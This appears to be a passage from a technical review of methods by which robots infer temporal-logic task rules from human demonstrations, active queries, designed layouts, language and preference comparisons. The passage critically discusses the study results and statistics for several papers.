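The 50% target maximizes the expected information from a question. Each candidate formula determines the teacher's answer, so the expected information is the entropy of the answer, which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The paper's example uses the two formulas from the planning section. Both forbid the fork and require the bowl, but only the strict one, which has probability 0.3, requires the plate before the bowl.

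| Robot's performance | Strict formula (0.3) | Loose formula (0.7) | Probability of "acceptable" | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | satisfied | satisfied | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| Bowl without plate | broken | satisfied | 0.7 | 0.88 bits |
| Fork | broken | broken | 0 | 0 bits |

The robot therefore puts down the bowl without the plate. With a violation weight of ε = 0.01, a "yes" raises the probability of the loose formula to 99.9%, and a "no" raises that of the strict one to 98%. To produce the performance, the program gives a reward of 1 for the chosen end state, 0 for states on the way there and −1 for all others, then learns a policy as usual.

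The method also works when the learner is already overconfident. After the woman's three demonstrations in her usual order, no performance has a probability near 50% of being acceptable. The closest are plate, fork, bowl and bowl, plate, fork, each at 2.8%. If the robot shows the first and she accepts it, that eliminates the full order, and the next query has a probability of 52%. If ε is very small, two queries raise the probability of her real rules from 1.3% to at least 96%, whichever of the tied performances the robot picks.

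The published score for an accepted query is harder to defend. It is 2ᴺ for a formula with N clauses, the same as for a demonstration. The size principle assumes that someone who knows the rules chose the example from the acceptable performances, but here the robot chose it. A "yes" shows only that the correct formula accepts this performance, so every formula that accepts it should get the same score. Under the published score, the robot's arbitrary choices count as evidence. If the robot happens to place the knife before the fork in a query about the plate, and the teacher accepts the performance, the odds of a "knife before fork" rule double.

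### Queries against further demonstrations

In the simulation, each run began with a reference formula that the program drew at random from the 2018 priors, and with two correct demonstrations. The world had up to five waypoints and five threats. The researchers then compared three ways of adding one to six further performances:

- In the active protocol, the robot chose queries by the 50% rule and received labels for them.
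- In the random protocol, the robot chose actions at random and received labels for the results.
- In the batch protocol, the learner received additional correct demonstrations.

They made 200 runs for each number of additional performances. The active and batch protocols reached similar entropies, but the active protocol had a higher median similarity to the reference, and its lead grew with more performances. Entropy fell more slowly under the random protocol.

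Confirmation bias explains the poor batch result only if the demonstrations were repetitive, and the paper does not report how much they varied. If five waypoints were visited in random order, about five false rules about their order would, on average, fit the first two demonstrations by chance, but only 0.08 would fit eight.

Another possible explanation is that a reference drawn from the prior, unlike those in the 2018 tests, omits on average two of the ten possible clauses about threats and waypoints. If the simulated demonstrator always visited an optional waypoint, or never touched a harmless threat, more demonstrations would have led the learner to mistake these habits for rules. A single accepted query that skips the waypoint corrects the mistake.

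The random protocol was a weak baseline. A robot that picks targets at random soon runs into a forbidden threat, and nearly every candidate formula rejects such a performance. A stronger baseline would have picked at random among performances on which the candidates disagree.

### Twenty-seven people teach a robot

The researchers then asked people to teach a robot arm to set a table with a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife. Fifteen people completed the study in person. When the pandemic stopped visits, another 12 took part over video and gave their demonstrations by commanding the robot remotely. Each person gave two demonstrations and answered three queries, then watched the robot set the table three times.

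In the fixed task, all five pieces had to go on the table. The plates and the bowl formed a stack, and nobody could pick up a piece again after placing it, so the dinner plate had to come first, then the small plate, then the bowl. The second task required only the dinner plate and the bowl, in that order. The fork and knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

| | Fixed task | Task with optional pieces |
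|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Most probable formula matched the reference | 14 | 2 |
| It differed by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| It differed by more | 3 | 2 |
| Median similarity of the posterior | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The second task looks harder, but six people are too few to establish that. If both tasks were equally hard, results on the second would be this bad or worse about 16% of the time. The similarity scores also exaggerate the difference. One superfluous clause lowers the score to 0.89 for the fixed task, which has eight clauses in the 2018 templates, and to 0.80 for the other task, which has four.

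The paper reports an average overall similarity of 0.86 in the introduction and a median of 0.83 in the results, which can both be correct because they are different statistics. Considerable uncertainty remained after three queries. The most probable formula was exactly right for 16 of the 27 people, but the median implies that at least three of those 16 had a posterior with an average similarity of 0.83 or less.

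The robot never set the table wrongly in the test executions. This is a good practical result but a weak test of the inferred rules, because copying one of the participant's demonstrations would have worked equally well. A harder test would have hidden a piece or required an order that the participant had not shown.

The reference specification in this study was the researchers' instruction to participants about which table to set. The participants then conveyed this task through demonstrations and labels. The results therefore show how well the method recovers an assigned task, but not whether it recovers rules that people already have.

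### Rearranging the scene

A robot that asks questions by performing the task must sometimes perform it wrongly. Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023) point out in *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design* that this requires failures to be safe. They have the person demonstrate instead, and change the surroundings so that the person's usual order of steps becomes inconvenient.

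They assume that people take short routes. The program first uses random layouts until it is fairly sure which regions the person must visit and which to avoid. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the order rules by how strongly the current posterior supports them.
2. Starting with the best supported, it reverses one rule after another until the reversed rules contradict each other or a random draw stops the process.
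3. It picks an order of goals that satisfies the reversed rules.
4. It places the last goal at random, plans the shortest safe path to it, and puts the other goals along that path in the chosen order.

In this layout, a person with no reason to choose another order will visit the goals in one that contradicts the rules the learner rates most probable. Constructing the layout directly avoids searching through all possible layouts, and even a coarse grid with six regions has about 53 billion of them.

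Sobti and colleagues tested this with twenty students who had little knowledge of robotics or temporal logic. The students used a keyboard to steer a dot around a screen, and had to visit four coloured diamonds while avoiding two maroon rectangles. They worked in four groups of five, and each group got one rule about order, written in plain language. Each student gave ten demonstrations in a fixed layout, ten in random layouts and ten in designed ones, for a total of 600. The inference followed the 2018 model.

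| Required order | Unchanging layout | Random layouts | Designed layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green, yellow | good | good | good |
| None | inferred an order that was not required | much better | best |
| Blue before green | did not converge | slow progress | low error within 10 demonstrations |
| Blue before green and before yellow | worse than designed layouts | worse than designed layouts | best |

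Sobti and colleagues report the savings as learning curves, not as a number of demonstrations saved. In principle, two well-chosen demonstrations could determine the rules of any of the three tasks that leave some freedom. If no order is required, for example, one demonstration and its reverse refute every order rule. Ten demonstrations is well above that minimum, but the program does not know in advance which rules the demonstrations will refute, and participants sometimes broke the real rules by mistake.

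The new error measure compares the sets of traces that two formulas accept, not their clauses. If the reference formula requires no order, a formula that requires a complete order shares 6 of 12 clauses with it, a similarity of 0.5. But that formula accepts only one of the 24 possible orders, so its error under the new measure is very large.

The method ignores some of the information it produces. Suppose visiting green before blue is the shorter route, but the person makes a detour to visit blue first. This is much stronger evidence for a rule than visiting blue first in a layout where that order is convenient. Chou and colleagues' method would give it more weight, but the 2018 likelihood gives both demonstrations the same score. Sobti and colleagues leave a connection with Chou's approach for future work.

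For the woman's table, it would help to move the fork nearest to her hand. If she picks it up first, that single demonstration eliminates the rule that the fork is placed last. If she still reaches past it for the plate, she may be following a rule or just a firm habit, and someone has to ask her which.

### Answers in words

The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* divides methods for obtaining a formula into those that take explicit input, such as a sentence, and those that learn from examples. Several newer methods do both, because a single sentence can resolve an ambiguity that remains after many examples. Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, start from a command such as "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube". Their program generates nine candidate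 formulas, asks the user whether the two steps must happen in sequence, and discards six of the candidates if the answer is yes.

They also get examples of failure without asking for them. They assume that people don't do more than they need to, so every shortened version of a successful demonstration counts as a failure. At the woman's table, all the shortened versions lack the fork, so they show that the fork is required but not whether it has to come last.

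A sentence can also be wrong or badly translated, and demonstrations can help correct it. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model both an explanation and the traces. If none of the model's formulas fits well enough, a solver recombines their parts into one that fits better. This produced better formulas than the language model alone in 12 of 17 case studies. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) instead has a language model answer the learner's questions about which performances are acceptable. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but the answers depend on the model's interpretation of the task description.

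*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of learning LTL formulas by asking questions. Its program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. It then looks for a trace that satisfies only one of two formulas, its current hypothesis and another from the list, and asks the teacher to label that trace. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the other formula without asking a question.

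The program found a formula equivalent to each of the 36 target formulas when it compared all rivals and the simulated teacher made no errors. It started with ten labelled traces and needed an average of 6.2 more when any trace was possible, or 2.5 in four simulated environments. The list held up to 5.1 million formulas.

These experiments also included an equal-weight version of the 50% rule, which prefers the trace that splits the remaining formulas most evenly. Compared with taking the rivals in order of size, it lowered the average from 16.2 labelled traces to 15.7, reducing the number needed beyond the ten initial traces by about 8%. When the program compares all rivals, most of the benefit seems to come from asking about any trace on which the candidates disagree, and the exact split matters less. An even split helped more when the program gave up after three rivals that produced no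 question.

Roy and Huang also let the teacher give hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Using correct hints to restrict the search reduced the number of labelled traces by 10% to 16%. But an incorrect hint could permanently exclude the target formula, and the success rate fell from 100% to between 54% and 74%. When hints only changed the order in which the program considered candidate formulas, incorrect ones did no harm, but correct ones saved almost no labelled traces. A Bayesian learner could instead raise the prior probability of formulas that agree with a hint without setting the others to zero.

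It could also tolerate a wrong label, whereas in Roy and Huang's method a wrong label would permanently delete the correct formula from the list. They leave human users and noisy labels to future work.

No query of any kind can separate two formulas that accept the same feasible performances. In their simulated taxi world, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are two such formulas. The stacked plates may have been a similar case. If a piece counts as placed only when it is in its proper position, nobody can place the small plate after the bowl, and a formula without the order rules accepts the same feasible performances as one with them. The posterior would then include those rules only because the likelihood gives more weight to longer formulas.

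### Preferences and neglected details

Yes-or-no labels cannot express that one acceptable performance is better than another. The woman might accept a fork at any time and still prefer it last. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) learn an automaton from comparisons in which a person prefers one performance, is indifferent, or considers the two incomparable. The automaton sorts performances into ranks, which describe a habit like the woman's more naturally than a rule she never stated. Given a suitable set of comparisons, their algorithm provably recovers the smallest correct automaton, but deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits the data is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

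Research on reward functions addresses the same problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a person who demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup but pays no attention to its distance from a laptop. The robot estimates which features of the task the person neglected and requests demonstrations that address them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot instead asks the person to choose between two performances and tells them which feature to watch. Neither method infers LTL formulas, but an LTL learner could also focus its questions on an uncertain clause. It could ask "Does it matter when I place the fork?", which is easier to answer than a request to judge a whole table setting.

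Such questions need careful wording. *ClarifySTL* (2026) uses language models to ask about unclear requirements before writing a formula. Three graduate students with experience in signal temporal logic judged up to 94.6% of the questions correct. Questions based on the wording of the requirement scored higher than questions based on comparing candidate formulas, and the comparison-based questions also scored below questions written by non-experts. A learner that turns a disagreement between two LTL formulas directly into a question could have the same difficulty.

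### What people do and what they say

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* directly compares inferred rules with rules that people stated. In the study, 35 people looked at eight boxes in which red, green and blue objects followed 12 rules. They then packed eight boxes according to the patterns they had noticed, described the patterns in words, and wrote them in a formal language that the researchers had just taught them. The rules concern position and contact, not time, and the program uses a significance test instead of a posterior. It keeps a rule if the probability that random placement would satisfy it in every demonstration is below 5%.

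The table gives the share of participants for whom each source contained the original rules, in groups of three.

| Original rules | Inferred from demonstrations | Stated in words | Written formally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| 4 to 6 | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| 7 to 9 | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| 10 to 12 | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |
| Average | 92% | 61% | 28% |

The researchers conclude that people leave out much of what they intend when they have to state it. But this may not explain the last three rules, which almost nobody mentioned even though the program found them in most people's boxes. The participants may have followed these rules without being able to express them, or they may have copied the look of the examples and satisfied the rules by accident, in which case the program inferred rules they did not have in mind.

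The table doesn't show which reading is right, because it lists only how many of the 12 original rules each source contained, not how many superfluous ones. Participants agreed that a box packed by the inferred rules matched their demonstrations, and disagreed that a box packed by the rules they had written formally did. This doesn't help much either, because superfluous rules would make a new box resemble the demonstrations even more.

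The researchers could have looked for superfluous rules by showing each participant a box that broke one inferred rule and asking whether it was still acceptable. The table-setting study already had the robot and the procedure for this. After the final test, its researchers could have asked each participant, one rule at a time, about the order rules that remained in the most probable formula.
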